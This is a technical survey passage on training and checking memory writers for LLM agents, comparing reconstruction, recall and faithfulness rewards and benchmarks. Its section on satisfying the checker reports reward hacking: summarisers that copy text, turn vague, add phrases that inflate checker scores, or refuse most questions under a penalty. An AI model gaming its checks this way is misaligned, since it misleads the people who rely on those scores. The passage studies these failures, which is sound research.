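SumOne's lead over CoMem on DeepSearchQA, 0.48 to 0.32, may have little to do with the reward. SumOne's training included web searches, while CoMem's main training used only programming tasks. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues retrained CoMem for search, it scored 32.0% on BrowseComp, another test of web research, against 28.1% for the same agent with its full history. On SWE-bench Verified, where both systems had relevant training, SumOne led by only 0.02. CoMem learned from one agent's behaviour but also worked well with another. It fixed 61.9% of the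 bugs when serving the second agent, compared with 62.7% for a version trained with that agent from the start.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, apply a similar idea to mathematical problems and puzzles. A frozen model reasons for 4,096 tokens, and a program samples eight ways it might continue. For each token $y_i$ of a continuation, they measure how much replacing the full reasoning $a$ with the shortened version $s$ changes its log-probability:

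$$\Delta_i(s) = \log p(y_i \mid s, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid a, y_{<i})$$

A plain average of these differences favoured copying the last part of the reasoning word for word, because the next few hundred tokens depend mostly on what came just before. Cao and Xie therefore give more weight to tokens that the model predicts better from the full reasoning than from the last part alone. The same problem would be severe for a memory carried between sessions. If a developer scored Monday's note by how well it preserved the assistant's next move on Monday evening, a note that described the last ten minutes and omitted the database might score well.

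With the weighting, a trained 1.7-billion-parameter summariser raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 55.3% to 59.3%. Training on the length penalty alone lowered it to 48.1%, so shorter summaries don't explain the gain. The trained summaries also kept more of the source in every setting. On one type of number puzzle, the share of source items in the summary rose from 33% to 57%, and the share of summary items that were absent from the source or contradicted it fell from 12.3% to 2.4%. The reward didn't measure reconstruction, so preserving useful behaviour can apparently produce broad coverage as a by-product.

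Some researchers reward both reconstruction and prediction. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) argue that reconstructing surface text misses underlying intentions that matter later, while rewarding only prediction encourages a writer to fabricate plausible text that points towards the target. Their reward has one term for how much a summary helps to predict task-relevant targets and another for how much it reveals about the previous summary and the new input. The method in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) can also reward summaries for both recovering past responses and predicting future ones. A reward with any term that depends on future targets is no longer task-agnostic.

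### MemTrain

SumOne's reward covers one summary at a time. *MemTrain* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a memory after a model has rewritten it several times. It joins 150 Wikipedia passages into a document of 24,000 to 40,000 tokens, chooses a name, number or other entity from one passage, and masks that entity throughout the document. The model reads the document in pieces of about 5,000 tokens and rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each piece. At the end, it has to name the masked entity from the memory alone.

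The entity appears nowhere in the text, so the model has to infer it from clues or may already know it. This final test therefore measures reasoning and prior knowledge as well as memory. Li, Xing and colleagues add a more direct test of memory called intermediate memory recall. They take the memory from a random point in the reading, mask a different entity in a piece the model had already read, and ask the model to fill the gap using the memory and the masked piece. The model has seen this entity before, so the answer is easy if the memory kept it.

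The reward for reading a whole document is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\hat y = y] + \frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where the first term is 1 if the final answer is correct, and $R_j$ is 1 if attempt $j$ at the recall test succeeds. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct final answer and six successes in eight recall attempts earn $1 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 1.375$.

Training gives this same reward to every memory update in the document. The reward is task-agnostic, because it comes from masked text rather than any later task. But it isn't immediate, because the first update gets its score only after the model has read the rest of the document. If each piece of the document were a separate session, this rule would create a cross-session incentive.

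MemTrain prepares a model for task training but does not replace that training. Li, Xing and colleagues compared MemTrain with MemAgent, a method that trains a model to read long documents in pieces and rewards it for correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy on questions about documents of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens.

| Training | 4B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the whole document in context | 21.97 | 20.80 |
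| MemTrain alone | 56.15 | 45.41 |
| Task training alone | 65.14 | 55.86 |
| MemTrain, then task training | 70.31 | 73.53 |

MemTrain alone scored 9 to 10 points below task training alone, so masked reconstruction was a worse reward than usefulness for this task, though it was a good first stage of training. Part of the combined system's advantage comes from its extra training. When Li, Xing and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the task for up to 300 more steps, the combined system's lead shrank from 5.17 points to 2.64.

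Without the recall test, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.28 after both stages, worse than with task training alone. In another version, the model still practised recall, but successful recall no longer added to the reward for writing the memory. This version beat the one without recall on documents of up to 56,000 tokens but did much worse on longer ones. Li, Xing and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to answer from poor memories instead of writing better ones.

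### From one task to many sessions

SumOne scored only 0.04 below the full history on both agent tasks but 0.30 below it on LongMemEval-S. Much of the difference is probably due to what the reader has besides the memory. An agent in the middle of a task still has its instructions and recent turns, and it can often reopen a file or rerun a search if the summary omits something. The reader in LongMemEval-S can't recover what the memory lost. Thursday's payroll assistant would be somewhere in between. It could rediscover that the tests need a database by running them, but not that the programmer wants to see plans.

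Training within a task also gives the writer information it would not have between sessions. SumOne's writer is given the agent's instructions and the turns that followed the history it is summarising, so it can predict fairly well what the agent will do next. Shen and colleagues' question-based training uses about 2,400 sessions from 50 long dialogues and is much closer to memory between sessions.

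A developer could compute SumOne's reward on a whole session with few changes, but an important one is needed if the system merges old notes into new ones. SumOne gives the reconstructor the earlier memory along with the kept context, and hides parts only of the new history. A summary therefore gets no credit for preserving an old entry. This makes sense if the system keeps old entries and adds new ones after them. But if the writer has to merge Monday's note into Thursday's, it could drop every old fact without losing any reward. To prevent this, the program would have to hide parts of the old note too, and withhold the rest of it from the reconstructor.

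Even then, small losses would build up. Jeong and colleagues point out that a detail missing from one summary is lost permanently unless it comes up again. If each rewrite keeps a given fact with probability 95%, the fact has about an 8% chance of surviving 50 rewrites. SumOne's agents compressed their history only about 1.6 times per search question and 2.5 times per programming task, so these tests hardly measure how losses build up.

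MemTrain offers better evidence on this point. Its 4-billion-parameter model, trained with both stages, scored 79.69 on documents of 7,000 tokens and 62.50 on documents of 896,000 tokens, which take about 175 memory updates to read. But both training stages reward early updates for results that come after later updates, so this durability may depend on credit that an immediate, local score excludes.

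## Checking a memory against its source

A faithfulness check compares the memory's statements with the source and lowers the score for anything the source doesn't support. A reconstruction reward such as SumOne's doesn't directly penalise an invented sentence. Researchers developed faithfulness checks for summaries of single documents and have recently begun to use them on memory that builds up over many sessions.

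A memory is faithful if its source supports everything it states. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) contrasts faithfulness with factuality, which is agreement with the world. Faithfulness also differs from relevance to later work and from coverage, since a faithful memory may omit almost everything in its source. Suppose that on Monday the programmer misremembered a rule and told the assistant that overtime starts after 38 hours a week, when the contract says 40. The table gives grades for four possible notes.

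| Note | Faithful | True | Good coverage | Relevant later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime starts after 38 hours. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The tests use version 16 of the database. (Correct, but nobody mentioned it.) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The tests need a local database, the bug was in overtime rounding, the programmer wants to see plans first, and the programmer is satisfied once the tests pass. (Nobody said the last part, and it is false.) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
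| The session began at ten past nine. | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A faithfulness check accepts the first note, which is wrong, and the last, which is useless. Adding "according to the programmer" would make the first note true as well as faithful.

### Entailment, questions and claims

One way to check a memory is to use a classifier trained on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. The classifier judges whether the source implies the memory. According to "How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?", researchers first tried this on summaries in 2019 and found that training on the standard entailment data transferred poorly to summaries. Long sources are also a problem, so SummaC, a checker from 2022, splits the source and the summary into small blocks, scores pairs of blocks for entailment and combines the scores.

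Another method, used in FEQA (2020) and QuestEval (2021), is to turn claims in the memory into questions and answer them from both the memory and the source. If a note places Monday's bug in holiday pay, a model can ask "Where was the bug?" and answer once from the note and once from the transcript. The answers "holiday pay" and "overtime pay" don't match, so the note loses points. This method detects inventions because its questions come from the memory, while a coverage test takes its questions from the source and detects omissions.

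Many recent checkers split the memory into separate claims and judge each one. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the resulting score as

$$\text{Faith} = \frac{\text{number of claims the judge finds supported}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

A note with four supported claims out of five scores 0.8. HalluScan's judge may use general knowledge as well as the provided context, so its score can mix faithfulness to the source with truth. Other checkers use smaller models trained for the job. AlignScore (2023) splits the text, scores the pieces with a model trained on a range of tasks, and combines the scores. MiniCheck (2024) uses a model trained on synthetic examples.

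Judging claims one at a time can miss errors in how a writer combines them. "The tests fail without a local database" and "the bug was in overtime rounding" are both faithful to Monday's session, but "the tests failed because of the rounding bug" is not. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) therefore argues for checking the relations and qualifications in an agent's memory as well as its individual facts.

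### How accurate the checkers are

LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, each with a source document and a human label. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that a system their company sells, which combines three models, scores 79.5%. The best single model on the leaderboard in November 2026 scored almost the same.

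GauntletScore accepts 82% of supported claims and catches 77% of unsupported ones. It does worse on summaries of media interviews, which are closer to session transcripts than most of the benchmark's other sources. There it accepts 91% of supported claims but catches only 58% of unsupported ones. At these rates, in a set of notes with 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, it would catch 29 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 83 supported ones. Training can still work with these mistakes if they are random, but a writer can learn to exploit them if they are systematic.

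The human labels are uncertain too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people re-examine benchmark labels alongside the models' judgments and concluded that fixed labels are a limited basis for evaluating checkers. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared language-model judges with one human annotator on 492 summary sentences. The most accurate judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark.

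A judge may also rely on what it already knows instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles with altered facts. It preferred a true but unsupported summary to one that matched the altered article in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were unaltered and the summary was unsupported. For memory, this matters most when a project departs from common practice. If a payroll system always rounds overtime down, a judge might accept a note that describes ordinary rounding.

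### What changes when the text is a memory

The source of a memory includes the earlier memory, which may be wrong, and a conversation in which people change their minds and the assistant makes mistakes. Finding a statement in the transcript is therefore weaker support than finding one in a news article. It matters who made the statement and whether anyone later corrected it.

A memory writer also revises and deletes entries. Deleting an entry adds no new claim, so a claim-by-claim score doesn't fall even when the entry was important. A revision can reverse the meaning of a passage while keeping its vocabulary. One source said that none of a church's mosaics had survived and that a Russian abbot had left a description. MEM1, a trained memory writer, stored that the abbot had described the mosaics as lively and covering the walls and dome.

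Finally, a false entry in memory can mislead the model in every session that loads it and spread to new entries, whereas a false sentence in a news summary misleads someone once. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that none of the memory systems it reviewed fully supported checking entries against evidence.

### TrustMem

Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to maintain a memory and check every update. The model reads a long input in chunks. After each chunk, it can write new entries, revise old ones or prune them. A frozen language model then acts as the verifier. It receives the chunk, the edits and the entries that the edits touch, judges three properties, and gives the update a score between 0 and 1:

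- Coverage: does the updated memory keep the important information from the chunk?
- Preservation: does valid earlier information survive, unless there is a good reason to change it?
- Faithfulness: does the chunk or the previous memory support all new and revised content?

Suppose the programmer asks on Thursday to see plans only before large changes. An update that revises the old entry to match passes on coverage, preservation and faithfulness. An update that deletes the entry and writes nothing fails on coverage and probably on preservation. An update that makes the right revision but adds that the programmer dislikes long variable names, which nobody mentioned, fails on faithfulness.

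Yang and colleagues use the score both as a reward and to rank updates. They were concerned that its absolute values might be unreliable, and expected it to be better at comparing candidates. From eight candidate updates, they take the highest and lowest scorers, provided that the gap exceeds 0.15, and add the loss

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

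Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the model's average log-probability per token for the better update minus its average for the worse one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference for a frozen reference model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as $\Delta_\theta$ increases relative to $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, which happens when training makes the better update more probable relative to the worse one. Yang and colleagues state that the candidates have the same chunk and previous memory, which avoids the unfair comparisons across sessions that Yan and colleagues described.

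The full reward for an update is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{act}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{ver}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{type}}$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well a reader answers questions from the final memory, $R_{\text{act}}$ checks that the edits can run, $R_{\text{ver}}$ is the verifier's score, $R_{\text{eff}}$ rewards brevity and $R_{\text{type}}$ checks that the content is specific. Later question answering has a weight of 1 and the verifier only 0.1, so raising the verifier's score from 0 to 1 earns as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy. The experiment therefore tests the verifier as an addition to a usefulness reward. It doesn't test whether a writer trained on the verifier alone would produce useful memories.

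Adding the verifier reward seems to help. On held-out data from the collection used in training, the full system averaged 66.3, and the version without the verifier reward averaged 58.7. Most of the loss was on tasks where the model learns to classify sentences from labelled examples, on which the score fell from 70.1 to 58.3. The score on retrieval questions fell less, from 76.4 to 72.1. A version that used the verifier's score as a plain reward, without the ranking, averaged 60.3. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether removing the verifier reward also removed the ranking. If it did, the plain reward added only 1.6 points and the ranking added the other 6.

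An earlier system, Mem-α by Wang and colleagues, raises doubts about why such rewards help. It used the same 4-billion-parameter base model and training collection, and its reward included the share of memory operations that a judge model found valid. The judge's instructions cover only form and type. Core memory must not be an empty placeholder, event entries should have a time and some context, and entries about facts should contain knowledge or information. The judge never receives the source, so it could accept "On Monday at 10:00 the programmer confirmed that passing tests are enough" even if nobody said it.

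Yet the judge's reward seems to have been just as valuable. Without it, Mem-α averaged 0.543. Wang and colleagues report 0.642 with it, but the plain mean of their seven scores is 0.619, which Yang and colleagues use. By that measure the gain is 7.6 points, the same as the gain from TrustMem's verifier. The match is a coincidence, and TrustMem keeps its own check of content type, so the two gains don't measure the same thing. But Mem-α's gain shows that an extra score for each update can help a great deal without checking faithfulness.

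Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check each update for major errors. TrustMem omitted key information in 8.08% of updates, corrupted a fact in 0.14% and invented one in 0.01%. These rates were 40%, 79% and 50% lower than the best competing result for each type of error. The reduction in omissions is the most convincing. The test set contains roughly 4,200 chunks, by Wang and colleagues' figures, so the drop in invented facts from 0.02% to 0.01% amounts to about one update at most. The judge's definitions of errors also closely resemble the verifier's, which may favour TrustMem because it was trained on them.

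### HaluMem

Results are less favorable on a test that other researchers designed. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that examines a memory system after each session instead of only asking questions at the end. They invented 20 users, gave each a life history with changing jobs, health and tastes, and generated conversations from it. The main version has about 30,000 rounds of dialogue, 14,948 "memory points" that the system should store or update, and 3,467 questions. A longer version adds irrelevant dialogue until each user's history reaches a million tokens. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct.

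The conversations include distractors, which are false statements the assistant makes about the user that the user neither confirms nor denies. A good system should not store them. GPT-4o compares what the system stored with the reference list. Recall is the share of reference points the system stored correctly, and accuracy is the share of stored entries that are correct, with partial credit for some.

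The table gives results for the main version. The last two rows come from Yang and colleagues, and AtomMem is another trained memory writer.

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
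| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| TrustMem | 56.7% | 67.8% | – | 46.8% | 48.6% | 55.2% |
| AtomMem | 0.3% | 87.5% | – | 2.1% | 93.6% | 31.3% |

None of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested exceeded 62% accuracy, which they interpret as a high rate of hallucination. The errors were concentrated in entries that matched nothing on the reference list, since 86 to 92% of the matching entries were correct. In the longer version, Supermemory stored more than three times as many entries and its accuracy fell to 30%, presumably because it stored so much of the irrelevant dialogue.

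Systems that stored more also tended to store more distractors. Memobase ignored 81% of the distractors but missed most of what it should have kept, while MemOS had by far the highest recall and ignored only 45%. (MemOS comes from MemTensor, where several of HaluMem's authors work.) All of these systems hallucinated in fewer than 2% of updates, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as reassuring. Most systems missed more than half of the updates, often because they had never stored the original fact, so they had few chances to update anything wrongly.

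TrustMem had the best recall and the best combined score for extraction (F1, 69.5) in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but the comparison left out MemOS, for which Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 79.7. TrustMem's accuracy of 67.8% can't be compared directly with its invention rate of 0.01%, because the data and definitions differ. The invention rate counts only major inventions per update, whereas HaluMem's accuracy covers every stored entry.

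### A nearly empty memory

AtomMem had the highest accuracy in Yang and colleagues' table, 87.5%, because it stored almost nothing. It recalled only 0.28% of the reference points. A developer who looked only at the share of correct entries would choose AtomMem over TrustMem. AtomMem's answers might also look trustworthy because it answered only 5.6% of questions falsely, the lowest rate in the comparison, but it failed to answer 64% for lack of information.

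AtomMem's result on HaluMem shows what such a score permits, though AtomMem wasn't trained to do well on HaluMem and so wasn't gaming the score. The claim-by-claim formula divides by the number of claims, so a memory with a single safe claim, such as "the programmer works on a payroll system", scores 1, and an empty memory has no defined score. A faithfulness reward therefore needs a separate reward for coverage, and TrustMem's verifier includes one.

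### How a writer can satisfy the checker

Copying is an easy way to be faithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) divided a news dataset into quarters by the share of each summary's words that came from its article, then trained a summariser on each quarter. The model trained on the quarter with the least copying took 50% of its summaries' words from the article, and human judges gave it an average faithfulness rating of 72%. For the model trained on the quarter with the most copying, the figures were 87% and 89%.

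These summarisers showed how much faithfulness copying alone achieves. Two methods designed to improve faithfulness raised it from 83% to 86% and 87%, but their summaries also copied more, and models trained on more extractive examples did at least as well at the same level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues then generated several summaries and chose the least extractive one that passed a checker. This gave 84% faithfulness and reduced the share of words taken from the article from 76% to 65%.

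Training directly on a checker's score can also make summaries vaguer. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a summariser when an entailment classifier accepted its one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour. Human raters found that the article fully supported 56.6% of the new summaries, compared with 27.3% before, and that the new summaries captured the main point better. The model didn't copy long passages.

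But the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's output changed during training, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". Losing detail this way can be harmless in a headline, but in a memory, changing "the tests need a local database" to "the tests need some setup" would remove the useful part.

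The classifier accepted 95% of the trained model's summaries, far more than the human raters did. But before training it had accepted 64%, already about 37 points more than the raters, and training hardly widened that gap. The model became more faithful without learning to exploit the classifier's errors much more than before.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found a much worse outcome with GRPO. They trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages and rewarded the share of sentences that a checker found supported. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the support rates for copied sentences and for those the model wrote itself, the reward is

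$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In human labels on one dataset, $s_c$ is 98.1% and $s_a$ is 87.8%. Copying half the sentences would raise the reward from 0.878 to about 0.93 without making the model's own sentences any more reliable. The table shows what a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model learned. "Copied" is the share of the text taken word for word from the passages, and the last column measures whether the answers contained the correct facts.

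| Training | Reward | Copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each penalty stopped the copying but led the model to avoid risk in other ways. Pham and colleagues' own method gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that the passages support and that add something to the question. It compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no credit for the good sentences around it. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate for self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

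Memory would need a different version of this remedy, because some things, such as error messages and commands, are worth copying exactly. A length limit would discourage wholesale copying, but it would also encourage omission. Even accurately copied text can mislead if it is out of date, as when a memory quotes Monday's instruction "Show me the plan first" but the instruction no longer applies on Thursday.

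Some wording raises a checker's score without adding any support. Ramprasad and Wallace took phrases common in highly rated summaries and appended them to others. Adding the fragment "the document discusses" raised MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49. On average, such additions raised the scores of SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. The scores from GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, barely changed. Prompted judges may not resist other tricks as well, since Xu and colleagues later found that filler and changes of style easily misled them.

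One response is to require several checkers to agree, because one checker may reject a phrase that another wrongly accepts. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trains only on pairs of summaries that all its chosen checkers rank the same way. The two summaries in each pair also use similar wording, so the model learns little from style. Requiring agreement should help against the quirks of individual checkers, but not against short or empty memories, which all of them would accept.

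### Which source to check against

TrustMem accepts a statement if either the new chunk or the previous memory supports it. *MEMOIR* (2026) similarly checks a merged digest against the memory entries it replaces or summarises, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that tells the judge to search hard for a fabrication. Both methods need only material that is already available. But if the check misses the invented line about passing tests in Monday's note, the writer can carry it into Thursday's note, and Monday's note will then count as support for it. The same can happen at each later update.

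Checking against the original transcripts gives later checks another chance to find the error, although a checker that missed it once may well miss it again. This also requires the developer to store and search the transcripts, and keeping them creates privacy risks. Checkers are less accurate on long sources. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81% for documents under 200 words and 77% for those of 800 words or more, though the mix of datasets also differed. A single user's history in HaluMem's main version is much longer, at about 160,000 tokens.

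*Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory library, Veracium, that accepts these drawbacks. It keeps a raw record of each event, retains old values when new ones replace them, and tracks where information came from. If a fact is supported only by something a third party wrote, Veracium can present it only as an unverified claim. A summary that mixes sources gets the trust level of its least trusted source. Without these rules, a summary of a stranger's email could present the email's claims as facts about the user.

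A compromise that takes less work is to store a short supporting passage with each entry. However, the writer chooses the passage, and "Memory Is a Derivation" considers that the real support may lie elsewhere in the history. A check limited to the attached passage would then reject a correct entry. It could also accept a misleading one if the writer attached the programmer's request to see every plan and left out the later exception for small changes.

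Even a complete transcript can support an old error. Suppose the assistant reads the invented line on Thursday and says that passing tests will be enough, and the programmer doesn't object. Thursday's transcript now contains the claim. HaluMem's distractors imitate this situation, and MemOS stored more than half of them. A stricter check would accept only the programmer's own words as evidence of what the programmer wants, though it would still pass a faithfully recorded instruction that later sessions shouldn't follow.

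## When an immediate score predicts later usefulness

A memory can be thorough and faithful and still help very little if later sessions turn out to need something else. The usefulness of a memory $m$ is the performance to expect from a reader that has it, averaged over the tasks that may follow:

$$U(m) = \sum_q p(q)\,a(m,q)$$

Here $p(q)$ is the probability that task $q$ comes up, and $a(m,q)$ is how well the reader does on that task with memory $m$, from 0 to 1. Usefulness therefore depends on the reader and the mix of later tasks as well as on the memory. On Monday evening, Thursday's task doesn't exist yet and Thursday's reader may be a different model, so any immediate score relies on assumptions about both. These assumptions can be rough, because GRPO compares several notes on the same session and the score mainly has to rank them correctly.

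### The argument for reconstruction

Reconstruction is attractive because it seems to need no forecast of later tasks. The argument for it has three premises:

- Anything a later task needs from Monday's session is in Monday's source.
- The reader can recover the whole source from the memory.
- A reader that can recover the source can do whatever it could have done with the source itself.

If all three are true, no later task need suffer because the reader has the memory instead of the source.

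The premise about the source is close to true by definition, since a memory can't supply information that its source never contained. The premise about the reader is true if the reader can write out the source and then read it, but this isn't the case for every memory in ordinary use. For example, in the Progressive Cramming experiments, a model could recite questions from a vector but could barely answer them.

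The remaining premise, that the reader can recover everything, fails under a length limit. The argument still roughly holds if recovery rarely fails. If the reader rebuilds the source exactly with probability $1-\varepsilon$, usefulness falls by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the tasks are, so with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the loss is at most two percentage points. But the chance of rebuilding a two-hour session exactly from a hundred-word note is practically zero, so for such notes $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

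To keep using reconstruction, a developer must instead assume that the more useful of two incomplete memories is the one that restores more of the source. The original argument doesn't support this assumption. A memory that restores 90% of a transcript doesn't help with a task that depends on the other 10%.

### Logs and preferences

Suppose repetitive server logs make up 70% of a source, the user's preferences 20% and other discussion 10%. The length limit leaves room for only one of two memories. Memory A summarises the logs well enough for a reconstructor to restore them, and memory B does the same for the preferences. Later, 5% of questions are about the logs, 80% the preferences and 15% the other discussion. For simplicity, assume the reader can answer every question about the part it can restore and no others.

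Memory A restores 70% of the source and has a usefulness of 0.05, while memory B restores 20% and has a usefulness of 0.80. A writer trained to maximize the share of the source that a memory restores will learn to write A, even though B is sixteen times as useful.

The ranking depends on the questions. If the share about the other discussion stays at 15%, A becomes more useful than B once more than 42.5% of all questions concern the logs. This could happen after an outage, when an engineer wants to know which errors appeared and in what order. If the questions were spread over the source in proportion to its length (70%, 20% and 10%), the share restored would equal usefulness. Using the reconstruction score to predict usefulness therefore assumes that every stretch of text is equally likely to matter.

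The conflict exists only because space is short. With room for both memories, both scores would favour keeping both.

The result also depends on how the score is calculated. Under teacher forcing, the reconstructor sees earlier log lines and can predict most later ones without any memory, so a summary of the logs scores little. Suppose that, without a memory, the logs take 0.2 bits per token to encode and the preferences take 3. In a source of 10,000 tokens, the logs then take 1,400 bits and the preferences 6,000. If each memory saves a tenth of the bits in its part, A scores 140 and B scores 600. SumOne's reward should fall in between, because it hides log blocks more often than other blocks but leaves similar log blocks visible.

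B scores higher in bits only because the preferences are harder to predict than the logs. If the logs were varied error messages that also took 3 bits per token to encode, A would score 2,100 bits and again come out ahead, even if nobody ever asked about the errors.

### Keeping what decisions depend on

Decision theory suggests keeping only what affects later decisions. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, work out what an agent must keep from its history to act as well as if it remembered everything. Let $H_t$ be the full history of observations and actions at step $t$, $Z_t$ the compressed version, $A_t$ the next action and $R_t$ its reward. They call $Z_t$ an information state if it meets two conditions:

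$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid Z_t, A_t]$$

$$P(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$$

To be an information state, the compressed version must predict the reward of any action, and its own next contents, as well as the full history does. Subramanian and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its actions optimally from an information state performs as well as one that has the full history.

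The full history is always an information state, which restates the reconstruction argument, but far less is often enough. In one of the paper's examples, a machine wears out gradually, and an agent can check its condition only by stopping it. However long the machine's records are, the agent needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then.

A stricter version replaces the condition on $Z_{t+1}$ with two requirements. The agent must be able to update the memory from the old memory, the action and the new observation, and the memory must predict the next observation. An information state can leave out log lines that keep arriving but never affect the reward, whereas a memory that must predict the next observation can't, because that observation includes more log lines. Predicting observations is a safer standard when the rewards are uncertain,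 but it can waste memory on irrelevant details, as reconstruction does.

Real memories meet these conditions only approximately. Suppose the memory's reward predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$ and its predictions of its own next contents by at most $\delta$. Over $T$ steps, the total reward lost is at most

$$2\,[\,T\varepsilon + (T-1)\rho\delta\,]$$

where $\rho$ bounds how strongly the expected future reward depends on what the memory contains. With ten steps, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.02$ and $\rho = 1$, the agent loses at most 0.56. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, that is out of a possible 10. Unlike the guarantee for reconstruction, this one can hold for a very short memory, because errors about irrelevant text don't count.

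However, this standard isn't an immediate score, because checking whether Monday's note predicts rewards requires knowing what Thursday's session will reward.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make a related argument about the models that agents use to plan. Their results concern models of an environment, so they apply to memory only by analogy. An agent plans by repeatedly estimating the value of a state $s$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

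$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing the action $a$), $v$ is the current estimate of how good each state is, and $s'$ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and estimates if they always give the same result in this calculation, even if they differ in every other way.

Grimm and colleagues prove that training a limited model to predict the environment as accurately as possible can fail to produce a model that is perfect for planning, even when one of the same size exists. In their experiments on simple navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, models trained for planning did better than models trained for accurate prediction, especially when capacity was limited. With the logs and preferences, the conflict also comes from lack of space.

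They also show that the two approaches agree when the set of policies and estimates is large enough. As the set grows, fewer models remain value equivalent to the real environment, until only a perfect model is left. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, for example, four independent policies and five independent estimates can leave a space of acceptable models with up to 200 dimensions. With four policies and ten estimates, only the true model qualifies. By analogy, a memory has to preserve the whole source if it must serve every conceivable task, but it can be much smaller if it only has to serve a few known ones.

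### Four training objectives compared

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, tested some of these ideas on written memory. Their agent works through simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). After each action, it rewrites a short text memory from the old memory, the action and the new observation. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model first learns by imitating recorded examples, and Choi and colleagues add one of four objectives to this stage:

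- Reward prediction: the model's internal state, after it reads the update and a reference memory, must predict a reward label recorded for that step.
- Successor prediction: the same state must predict an embedding of the next context.
- Reference matching: the state must match an embedding of the reference memory.
- Update stability: small changes to the incoming memory must not cause larger changes in the state.

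They then trained each version further with reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, without the added objectives. The table shows results on tasks the model had not seen in training.

| Added objective | ScienceWorld score | After further training | ALFWorld success | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.23 | 42.11 | 92.54% | 92.54% |
| Reward prediction | 49.01 | 50.48 | 95.52% | 94.78% |
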